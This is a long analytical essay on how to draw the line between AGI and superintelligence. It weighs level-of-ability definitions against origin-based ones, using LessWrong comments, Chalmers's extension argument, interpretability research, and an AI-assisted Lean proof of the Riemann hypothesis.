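One LessWrong commenter suggests reserving "ASI" for the level of capability that follows a software-only singularity, a runaway improvement in AI that comes from better software without waiting for new chips or factories. The commenter argues that if an AGI is equivalent to a human for the purpose of developing a civilisation, then a large collective of AGIs is at least as capable as humanity, and also has the advantages of being software. People have therefore started to call such a collective "ASI", which leaves no word for AI that is qualitatively more capable than humanity.

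This proposal uses a process to identify a level of ability. A system that reached the same level by another route would presumably count too, so the proposal differs from the builder version. But if software improvements ran out after a modest gain, "what follows the singularity" would be little better than the AGIs that started it. The commenter acknowledges this by assuming that the singularity advances capabilities a lot, and wonders whether "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) might be a more stable label.

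Another LessWrong comment redefines both terms. It ties AGI to unbounded technological progress, the point at which AI systems could eventually make all the progress humanity could have made, and more, without human help. It ties ASI to technological maturity, roughly the point at which little remains to invent within the laws of physics. In this scheme, an AI that merely did every human job, including new ones, would be closer to AGI. The commenter gives an 80–90% chance of reaching the AGI milestone by 2032–2035, but thinks that such AGIs might learn slowly and that superintelligence might not arrive until decades later.

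Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has a similar test for AGI. According to a post that Coinlive reproduced, an AI is an AGI if, given robot bodies, it could keep civilisation going after every human suddenly disappeared. He reserves "ASI" for when a human in the loop no longer adds anything to what the AI produces. His example is chess, where he thinks this happened only within the past decade. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so by his reckoning chess programs could beat the best human player more than fifteen years before human help stopped improving their play.

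Buterin's test concerns people who work alongside a finished system, while the builder version concerns people who are trying to make one. A chess program may gain nothing from a human partner even though humans wrote it.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines a test of ability level with a test of self-improvement. To reach its highest category, superintelligence, a system must beat groups of human experts by a statistically significant margin on every family of tasks tested. The system must also keep improving itself at an accelerating rate and score near the maximum for coordination and for acting in the physical world.

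The margin for each family is the average difference between the system's and the experts' scores, divided by its standard error. A suggested threshold is 2. Suppose the system is ahead by half a point on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks.

- With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1, so the margin is 0.5 and the system fails.
- With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so the margin is 5 and the system passes.

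The longer test doesn't make the system any better, only makes it more certain that a tiny lead is real. The margin therefore can't separate a system far above the experts from one just above them, and that distinction depends largely on the self-improvement condition. Whether a system meets that condition depends on what it does next, not on who made it, so a human-built system could qualify, while a system whose design was beyond human ability would not if it had stopped improving.

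### What happened and what could have happened

A defender of any of the three versions still has to choose whether to classify a system by how it was actually made (the historical reading) or by whether humans could have made it (the modal reading).

The historical reading has the advantage that investigators could in principle consult the records, but most real histories mix human and AI work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) described AI as already speeding up its own development, with people involved at each step. People decided which algorithms found by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to put into use, validated the chip designs that AlphaChip produced, and reviewed the papers of a system called AI Scientist. AI has taken on more of this work since then, but people still contribute, so someone has to decide how large AI's contribution must be to change the classification.

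Counting hours or lines of code isn't enough to apply the builder version. AI systems might write 99% of a program that any competent engineer could have written, while people contribute a single idea without which the project would have failed. The contributions that matter are those no human could have made, and identifying them requires asking what humans could have done, which is the modal question.

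The modal reading also needs a definition of "could", starting with how much time and how many researchers humans are allowed. Suppose that designing a certain system takes a million person-years, and that the work divides perfectly among researchers. Ten thousand people would need a century. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would finish in about five weeks. If humans are allowed unlimited time, they could have built the system, so it is an AGI. If they are allowed only a decade, they could have built it only with at least 100,000 researchers.

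This matters for the common story in which human-level AI builds superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives a version in which AI systems that reach human-level intelligence would be able to develop systems that surpass it. But if machines no better than people at research can do this, people can too, unless the machines have the advantage of numbers or speed. A defender of the builder version must either limit the time and number of researchers allowed, or say that human-level systems first build slightly better AI researchers, which build better ones in turn, until the designers surpass any human.

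What humans can build depends on which tools they may use, a problem like the one that led Genewein and colleagues to limit their human experts to the technology of 2010. Without computers, nobody could train even a small modern network. But if people may use any tool they can make, including an AGI, then humans can build any system that AGI can lead to. The rule could allow ordinary computers but exclude any tool that makes research decisions. AI coding assistants are hard to classify under that rule, and the LessWrong reader who expects humans to build superintelligence directly assumes those humans will use such assistants.

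Judging what people "could" build also requires holding computing power roughly fixed. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis discusses Cyc, which tried to build AGI by encoding experts' knowledge as explicit rules. It reached about 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Ruthenis considers the approach doomed, but thinks that a Cyc running on a computer the size of Jupiter could probably defeat humanity. If he is right and we ignore limits on computing power, people could have built a dangerously superhuman system by a method that any programmer can follow.

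Finally, a usable modal reading has to exclude luck, because someone typing digits at random could in principle produce a trained model's weights. Roughly, a system is beyond human construction if no human team of a stated size, with a stated amount of time and computing power and no tools that do research for it, could find and carry out a method that reliably produces such a system. These limits are a matter of choice, and doubling the permitted team size or time may reclassify some superintelligences as AGIs even though the systems themselves haven't changed.

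### The same weights with different origins

The two systems compared at the start, one designed by humans and one by an AI, did equally well on every task. They could still have differed internally in a way that a new task might have revealed. A stricter test of the construction account removes that possibility.

Suppose a human team trains a model and saves the weights in a file. In another laboratory, more-than-human AI researchers use a different method and arrive at the same network with identical weights, which is very unlikely but possible. On the historical reading, the first file contains an AGI and the second a superintelligence, even though no one could tell which was which by examining the files.

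The modal reading avoids this result. As with the earlier pair, both count as AGI because a human team built one of them.

Ruthenis draws a distinction that passes a different version of the test, in which two systems behave alike but differ in structure. He imagines a lookup table that lists every possible sequence of observations with the actions a general intelligence would choose. Given a computer able to run it, the table would be an AGI for all practical purposes, but he denies that it would be one structurally. The difference would be visible to anyone who inspected the two systems, and it would have practical effects, because the table's imitation gets rapidly worse as the available computing power shrinks. Identical files have the same structure as well as the same behaviour, so a defender of the historical reading can't appeal to such a difference.

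The modal reading also has drawbacks. One human-made example proves that people could build a system, but no comparable observation proves that they couldn't. Even a hundred failed projects might mean only that nobody had yet had the right idea. A defender of this reading could call a system a superintelligence for years and then have to withdraw the label when someone found a simple way to build it.

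Anyone can copy a file, so "building" must mean making a system without starting from a finished one. Distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a subtler case. A human team could use this well-understood technique to reproduce much of what a superintelligence can do. On the teacher version, the result may still be a superintelligence, because it learned from a more-than-human source. The builder version needs a further rule about whether a team that relies on such a teacher is working by human ability alone.

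### The four combinations

Level and buildability can combine in four ways. The table uses the builder version on its modal reading.

| | Humans could build it | Humans could not build it |
|---|---|---|
| **About human level** | A known recipe yields a system as able as the median person. Both accounts: AGI. | A mind as able as a person has a design that people are too limited to find. Level account: AGI. Construction account: superintelligence. |
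| **Far above human level** | The same recipe on an enormous computer yields a system that outdoes every research institute. Level account: superintelligence. Construction account: AGI. | Only more-than-human researchers could find the design. Both accounts: superintelligence. |

A mind could be human-level and still be beyond humans' ability to design, since having an ability doesn't mean being able to build something else that has it. People recognised faces for thousands of years before anyone could make a machine do it. Human intelligence might have turned out to be just enough to run a civilisation but not to work out how to build another human intelligence.

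A mind also doesn't need a designer more intelligent than itself. Evolution produced human brains through a process that involves no understanding. People might also copy a brain without knowing why it works, by recording its structure in enough detail to run it on a computer. A defender of the account has to say whether copying a brain counts as building a mind. If it does, the top right of the table may be empty even if nobody could design a human-level mind from scratch.

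If there can be human-level systems that humans could not have built, the construction account as stated gives a strange result. A machine that did a clerk's job about as well as the clerk would be a superintelligence merely because nobody could have designed it. The natural fix is to require superhuman ability as well, so that a superintelligence is a system far above human level that humans could not have built. The account then needs a threshold of ability, so it faces the same questions as the level account about which tasks count, what baseline to use, and how far above it a system must be.

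The bottom left is harder to resolve. If the LessWrong reader guessed correctly that humans will directly build a system as capable in the real world as AlphaZero is at board games, that system belongs there. Nearly everyone would call it a superintelligence. Someone who holds the construction account would have to call it an AGI, even if it outperformed every expert on Earth, or else deny that people will ever build such a system, which is a prediction about AI that no definition can make true.

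### Whether origin makes a kind

The best reason to accept the construction account is that it explains why human level should matter at all. On a scale of ability, human level is one point among many and stands out mainly because people are familiar with it. It has special importance in building AI because until recently only humans built it, and the construction account marks the limit of what their competence can contribute.

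To illustrate what such a limit might look like, suppose an AI researcher picks the better of two designs 90% of the time, a human researcher picks it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI alone is right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and the human alone is right in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time. Unless the human could tell when the AI was wrong, a laboratory would make better choices by ignoring the human's vote than by letting the human overrule the AI.

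However, Buterin's limit isn't quite the one the builder version needs. The human in the example is still right more often than chance, so a patient team of such people might eventually have reached the same design. People can stop contributing to a project long before it produces something they could never have built alone. The argument from human competence is therefore a good reason to draw a line somewhere in the development of AI, but the most natural place for it is earlier than the builder version puts it.

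Critics can also object that the account describes how a system came about, not what kind of system it is. Vitamin C from a factory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange, so it doesn't need a separate chemical name. Bostrom declines to say how a superintelligence works inside, which suggests that he would also classify a system by what it can do, regardless of where it came from.

A defender of the historical reading might reply that some useful categories depend on origin. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if no machine can distinguish it from a real one, and people have good reasons to care. This reply makes the historical reading coherent, but those reasons exist because the law gives one printer a special status. Treating two identical files differently would require a comparable reason, and their future behaviour can't provide one.

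The modal reading has a better answer. All copies of a system share the property of being beyond human construction, whether or not humans have tried to build one. This property depends on what humans are like, but so does being better than humans at most tasks, so neither account describes a machine purely in itself. Knowing that a system is far above human level lets us predict how it will do on a task, while knowing that it is beyond human construction lets us predict who will be able to make another.

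Using the second fact as the definition still has a drawback. The LessWrong post says that superintelligence requires learning things people don't know, which is an interesting claim because it might be false. If "superintelligence" meant a system that can't come from human teaching, the claim would be true by definition and no experiment could test it. Writers who want it to remain a discovery about AI have to identify superintelligence in some other way first, and most do so by level of ability.

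## What it means to understand a method

The understanding version of the construction account defines superintelligence as AI that cannot be produced by any method humans understand, so it depends heavily on what counts as understanding a method. Dog breeding shows that "understanding" can mean different things. To get better sheepdogs, a shepherd breeds the dogs that work best, then does the same with their puppies. Shepherds knew this procedure long before genetics explained why it works. But neither the shepherd nor the geneticist can explain how a border collie's brain turns the sight of a straying ewe into a run to the left.

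Someone can know how to carry out a method without knowing why it works, and can know both without understanding what it produces. In AI, people have made very uneven progress on these three kinds of understanding.

### What people know about today's models

People know the training procedure. It exists as code that engineers can read, and anyone with the code, the data and enough chips could run it again. Companies keep many details secret, but some people still know them.

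Researchers know part of why training a neural network works. Training changes each weight according to its slope, which is how fast the penalty for wrong predictions rises as the weight rises. If raising a certain weight by 0.01 would raise the penalty by 0.002, the slope is 0.2. Training then lowers the weight, say by 0.02, and the penalty falls by about 0.004. Calculus explains why billions of such adjustments make a network better at predicting its training text, but nobody has an equally good explanation of why the same network can then find the bug in a program it has never seen.

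With a full explanation, developers would also know what their procedure lacks. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows what separated the models of 2025 from human generality. The difference might have been only scale, since human brains are broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger, or it might have been one new algorithm, or four.

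People understand the finished system least of all. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the insides of language models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". As a result, models keep surprising the people who made them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that creators and users routinely discover new capabilities in a large model even years after its training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to reveal what it should withhold, which people can discover only by trying them.

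### Prosaic AGI and grown AI

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "prosaic AGI" to AI that can replicate human behaviour but whose builders have found no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. They would still learn something from building it, such as which known approaches succeed, and the surprising fact that no new idea was necessary. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and thought the previous 30 years had shown how much learning algorithms could do with plenty of computing power and data.

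The term "prosaic" describes what an AI's builders know and sets no upper limit on the AI's ability. Christiano applied it to superhuman AI as well, and thought programmers could already write code that might produce such AI, given enough computing power and some adjustment.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same situation in their book by saying that AI is grown, not crafted. *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI from MIRI, the research institute where both work, makes the argument by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told an interviewer that people designed the learning algorithm, and he compared this to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm is applied to data, it produces networks that nobody designed. Developers can't say what each weight in a model is for, the way an engineer can for each beam in a bridge. MIRI concludes that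 developers have little ability to predict how a new system will behave or to shape its goals precisely.

Both ideas count against the understanding version. MIRI's great fear is that people will build superintelligence with roughly today's methods and today's understanding. They couldn't do so if it required a method beyond human understanding in some way that today's methods are not. MIRI stresses human ignorance as strongly as anyone, but it doesn't expect that ignorance to stop people from building superintelligence.

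### A strict reading and a loose one

A defender of the understanding version has to say how much understanding is enough. If understanding a method requires understanding the systems it makes, then people don't understand any current training method, and today's general-purpose chatbots already count as superintelligence. That includes small ones that run on a laptop and make obvious mistakes.

Suppose instead that knowing the procedure is enough to understand a method. If a company then scales up today's methods until the resulting system outperforms every research institute, that system counts as an AGI. This loose reading might even mean that nothing counts as a superintelligence, because every AI system comes from running programs, and a patient person can follow any program one instruction at a time, including one that superhuman researchers wrote.

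The natural compromise is to say that people understand a method if they know why it works. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "understand". A doctor can understand vaccination without being able to trace every antibody in a patient. But current explanations of why training works are partial, so someone would have to decide how complete an explanation must be, and that choice would determine where superintelligence begins.

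The defender can also reply that the understanding version concerns what people could ever understand, so on the strict reading a chatbot would be a superintelligence only if people could never understand how it works. Whether they could depends partly on how far interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, can advance.

### Whether people could come to understand the models

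The most ambitious form of this research tries to reverse-engineer a network by splitting it into parts that people can interpret and describing how they work together. This was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, although the team did not consider them reliable enough for a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

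The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. When asked which river flows through the capital of France, a model might represent "Paris" before it produces "Seine", and the lens could reveal this without showing how the model got from one to the other. The lens estimates how small changes at an intermediate layer would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's internal states into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings.

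An explanation can also look convincing but be worthless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives.

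*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding but concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests. One kind of test scrambles whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and measures whether the model performs worse, which it should not do if the explanation is complete.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is much more hopeful. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons (its simple processing units), even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that researchers had misread neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The responses of one neuron, for example, look arbitrary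 to someone who doesn't know how they developed. It first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques would work on those companies' unpublished designs. Even a complete list of neurons and their jobs would leave a lot to explain, just as someone can know the meaning of every word in a tax code and still be unable to say what a company owes.

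Researchers have no good reason to think the models will always be incomprehensible, but they have not proved otherwise. On the strict reading, whether an ordinary chatbot is a superintelligence would depend on how much of its workings interpretability research can eventually explain. This is a flaw in the definition, because people can already see that the chatbot is not one.

### Predicting or reproducing the result

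A defender might replace "understand" with something easier to test, such as the ability to predict what a method will produce. Developers can predict some results of training. If each tenfold increase in computing power has cut the average penalty by a tenth, from 3.0 to 2.7 and then to 2.43, they can guess that the next one will bring it to about 2.19. But they can't tell from this whether the new model will be able to design a drug. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting which capabilities will arise in training, and how a model will behave in new situations, as open problems.

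The test also has to specify how detailed the predictions must be. A chess beginner can confidently predict that the program Stockfish will win, but could not predict its moves without running it or playing as well as it does. MIRI similarly argues that developers could not foresee a superintelligence's strategies because they are not superhuman themselves. If predicting overall results is enough, people might understand the method behind a system that outperforms them at everything, and that system would count as an AGI. If they have to predict each decision, they will fail whenever the system is good enough to find options they would miss. The test would then measure the system's ability, as the level account already does.

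Reproducing the result is a weaker requirement. A team could repeat a training run from different random starting weights and get a different network with similar scores, without learning why either works. The graduate students who follow a recipe discovered by AI would also meet this requirement, so it amounts to the loose reading.

### Checking a proof that nobody understands

The remaining fix is to require that people can check the result. Checking seems closer to understanding, because someone who has verified a result has a reason to trust it beyond having followed the instructions. A mathematical proof found with AI in November 2026 shows how much checking a result can differ from understanding it.

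The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line and, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length was about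 60,000 pages.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the code assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

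People could reproduce the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and check it about as thoroughly as anyone can check a proof, without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting its ideas would take years.

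Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter than the original and passed the same kinds of checks. They also made an edition of about 300,000 lines for people to read. It is about four times as long as the compact version, which suggests that length was only part of the difficulty.

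Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derived the hypothesis from thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proved outright. The Lean code has no such gaps, so a computer could verify the whole argument while the best available account for human readers was still incomplete.

Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof attempt, written without AI, came out on the same day as Alpöge's release. Another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, several readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its publication. People could follow Masullo's argument, but these reports gave them reason to doubt it. They could trust Alpöge's argument without being able to follow it.

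A readable explanation may not describe the argument that the computer checked. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Someone who understood the written proof would therefore still not understand the argument that Lean certified.

People can check something without understanding it. They have been able to check Alpöge's proof since 21 November, but no mathematician would say they have understood it since then. Checking is also hard to use as a test of whether people understand a general AI system, because nobody has an exact statement of what the system should do in every situation it might face. The people who checked the proof had an exact statement to compare it with.

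Where people have exact tests, developers can also use them to train AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof should generalise to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". If Yudkowsky is right, AI may surpass people by the most on tasks where people can still check the results. Defining superintelligence as AI whose results people can't check would then exclude AI's most clearly superhuman achievements.

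## Whether known methods stop at human level

The level account and the construction account separate AGI from superintelligence at the same point only if known methods stop working near human level. Chalmers argues that a method good enough to reach human level would probably go at least somewhat further.

### The extension argument

The argument uses three premises to get from what Chalmers calls "AI", which is at least as intelligent as the average human, to "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

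1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

It follows that AI+ will come within decades of AI unless something prevents it, such as a war, a loss of interest or a ban on research. A successful ban would not refute the argument, because its conclusion is about what people would be able to build.

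An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers says that the second and third premises follow directly from this definition, so the argument depends mainly on the first.

Some methods of making intelligence fail the test. Biological reproduction has produced every human mind so far, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar limit. Once a simulation of someone's brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulation might still help people find an extendible method, because they could run emulated researchers on faster hardware, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. That would be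 enough for Chalmers's argument, which requires only that a non-extendible method would soon lead to an extendible one.

He thinks machine learning could be extended past human level, because people who had reached human level with it could probably improve the learning algorithm and continue the learning process. He says the same of artificial evolution, and of writing an AI's program by hand, since people can improve almost every program. The LessWrong wiki also includes a list by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of features that would make a human-level AI easy to extend. For example, people could give it more computing power, copy it, or edit it.

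In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he left open which method would succeed. Machine learning has since produced the most general systems that exist, which makes the first premise more plausible than it was then.

The third premise is less secure than he suggests, because an improvement has to be large enough to cross the whole range from the average human to the most intelligent one. Suppose the average person scores 100 and the most intelligent person scores 200. A method that people can easily improve from 100 to 130 is extendible by the definition, but it doesn't yield AI+. The argument therefore depends on the further assumption that the human range is narrow compared with how far a good method can be improved.

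It also matters how far beyond the human range the method goes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small, finite extension to get from AI to AI+. He does not expect a single method to lead all the way to superintelligence, and thinks increasingly intelligent systems will invent new ones.

Whether the extension argument separates the two accounts therefore depends on the threshold for superintelligence. Morris and colleagues set theirs just above the best human, a level a general system could reach through an extended human method. On that threshold, people could build a superintelligence by a method they understand, so the accounts disagree. Chalmers sets a much higher threshold, as do Genewein and colleagues. The extension argument doesn't rule out that human methods might stop working somewhere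 between the best human and those thresholds, in which case the accounts would agree.

### Two possible ceilings

Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, which is one possible reason to reject the extension argument. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently. Computers also have advantages other than better reasoning. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and that developers can enlarge a machine's working memory or pool what many copies have learned. Chalmers says that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us, even if its reasoning were no better than theirs.

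A subtler version is that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that every small change to a mind like ours makes it worse, even though very different minds could be better. A process that improves only in small steps could get stuck there. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that some gradual path upwards probably exists, and that designers can also make large changes at once, as when an aircraft engineer replaces a propeller with a jet engine without building a series of flyable hybrids.

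The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objects more formally that an ordinary computer can never create a machine able to compute anything that ordinary computers can't. Chalmers answers that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If human brains are themselves ordinary computers in this sense, then a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of it.

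The other possible ceiling is that people can create minds only up to their own level, even if better minds are possible. This is closer to the construction account, which says that going beyond human level takes more-than-human ability. One reason to believe in this ceiling comes from the engineer Igor Aleksander, who argued that designing a more-than-human intelligence would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers replies that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. Developers have since built models that outperform people at many tasks without having a complete theory of either human minds or the models, which supports his reply.

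If people's ability to build minds has a limit, it might lie at the level of a dog, a clerk or a whole university. A limit at human level would be a coincidence unless something linked it to human ability. One possible link is imitation, because a system that learns by imitating people might be held to their level.

The material a method works on can also limit it. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks proposed a parody of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a "superteacher", trained to surpass every existing teacher, trains even better teachers and sets off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that this would fail because simple extensions of teacher training may not produce a superteacher and because pupils' brains have a limited capacity. AI developers, unlike teachers, can enlarge the network they train. The parody still illustrates that a method can be very good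 at producing ordinary competence without being extendible beyond it.

### Evolution as a maker

Evolution produced intelligent beings through variation and selection, without any intelligence or foresight. It is a counterexample to the old intuition that nothing can give what it doesn't have, which may be why the idea that makers can't build anything more intelligent than themselves appeals to people.

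Chalmers uses evolution to argue that people can reach human-level AI. If a process without intelligence produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it much faster by using their own. The argument leaves three things open.

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and had far more material than any laboratory. The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggests that people may never reproduce such a complex process. Chalmers answers that artificial evolution only has to find some route to an intelligent system, not repeat that history. He admits that he can't prove a short enough route exists.

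Intelligence may also have evolved by luck, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out. Whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or only one in a billion, everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce. Signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved it separately, are better evidence because we would exist even if octopuses were not intelligent. Because of these doubts, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and rested his case for human-level AI mainly on brain emulation.

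Evolution has so far produced nothing more intelligent than a human. It disproves the principle that nothing can surpass its maker, but it doesn't show that intelligent makers can build something with more general intelligence than their own. To judge whether humans can, people have to examine the methods available to them.

### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four such routes, which developers could follow at the same time, but are uncertain how far each one leads. For the construction account, it also matters whether people could follow each route using methods they understand.

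**Scaling.** The most familiar route is to train larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance has often improved fairly predictably with scale, and people could follow this route by repeating a procedure they already use. If effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody knows how much ability this would add. Chess programs, for example, need good ways to decide which moves are worth searching, as well as the power to search more of them. Developers may also run short of money, energy, chips or high-quality human text. These shortages could stop people from reaching superintelligence, but they would not mean that the method was beyond human understanding.

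**New paradigms.** Researchers might instead change the method. Genewein and colleagues distinguish gradual changes, such as letting today's networks keep learning after training, from real shifts, such as a completely new kind of network. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current method needs at least some additions to reach AGI. People have found new methods before, and nothing suggests that the next one must be too difficult for them to find or understand. But the search may become slow. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. If AI research becomes harder in the same way, whether people "could" find the next method will depend on how much time they are allowed.

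A third possible way past human level is to connect many AGIs into something like a company, a research institute or a market. Genewein and colleagues argue that such a group could solve problems too hard for any of its members, as human institutions do. It could also be much better coordinated than a human institution. For example, an AGI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

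This route is a serious problem for the idea that the two lines coincide, because it requires no improvement in the method that made the AGIs. People who can build one AGI can copy it, given enough computers. Even brain emulation, which is not extendible by itself, would let them fill an institute with copies of a good scientist. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would be a step from AGI to ASI.

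But copies may gain less from working together than different people do. Suppose 101 systems vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are identical copies that always make the same mistakes. Developers can give copies different instructions or information, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much this helps a group of similar models.

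People might also build a successful collective without being able to explain why it works. Nobody designs a market's prices, and abilities that emerge from many interacting agents are poorly understood. People would still understand the method on the loose reading, since they would know how to make the copies and connect them. They would not understand it on a stricter reading, but by that standard they would not understand the single models they started with either.

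**Recursive improvement.** On the last route, AI systems take over more and more of the work of improving AI. This route fits the construction account best because it is the only one of the four that, by definition, moves research from people to machines. But it doesn't necessarily take development beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues note that AGIs no better than people at AI research could still accelerate it just by being numerous and fast.

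Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue, which suggests that people still choose the direction. Anthropic describes this shortfall in judgement as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor without help.

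### Computing power and better algorithms

Recent progress gives some indication of which routes developers have been following. Researchers usually divide it into growth in computing power and improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that needs less computing power to reach the same capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the size of this saving. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability, and then used a simple equation:

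C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and the logarithm is natural. k measures how much capability rises with computing power when the recipe stays the same, and b measures how good the recipe is, including its data.

Ho and colleagues measured k by comparing models of different sizes within three families released by Meta, because the models in each family shared a recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. They also found that b had risen by about 0.297 a year among leading models. To get the same yearly gain from computing power alone, developers would have had to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so better recipes cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

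The estimate is very uncertain, ranging across the three families from no improvement to a fiftyfold saving each year, mostly because k is hard to measure. The central figures still give a rough idea of how much progress came from better recipes and how much from more computing power. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If better recipes contributed 0.3 points of that rise, they account for a little over half of it, and more computing power accounts for most of the rest.

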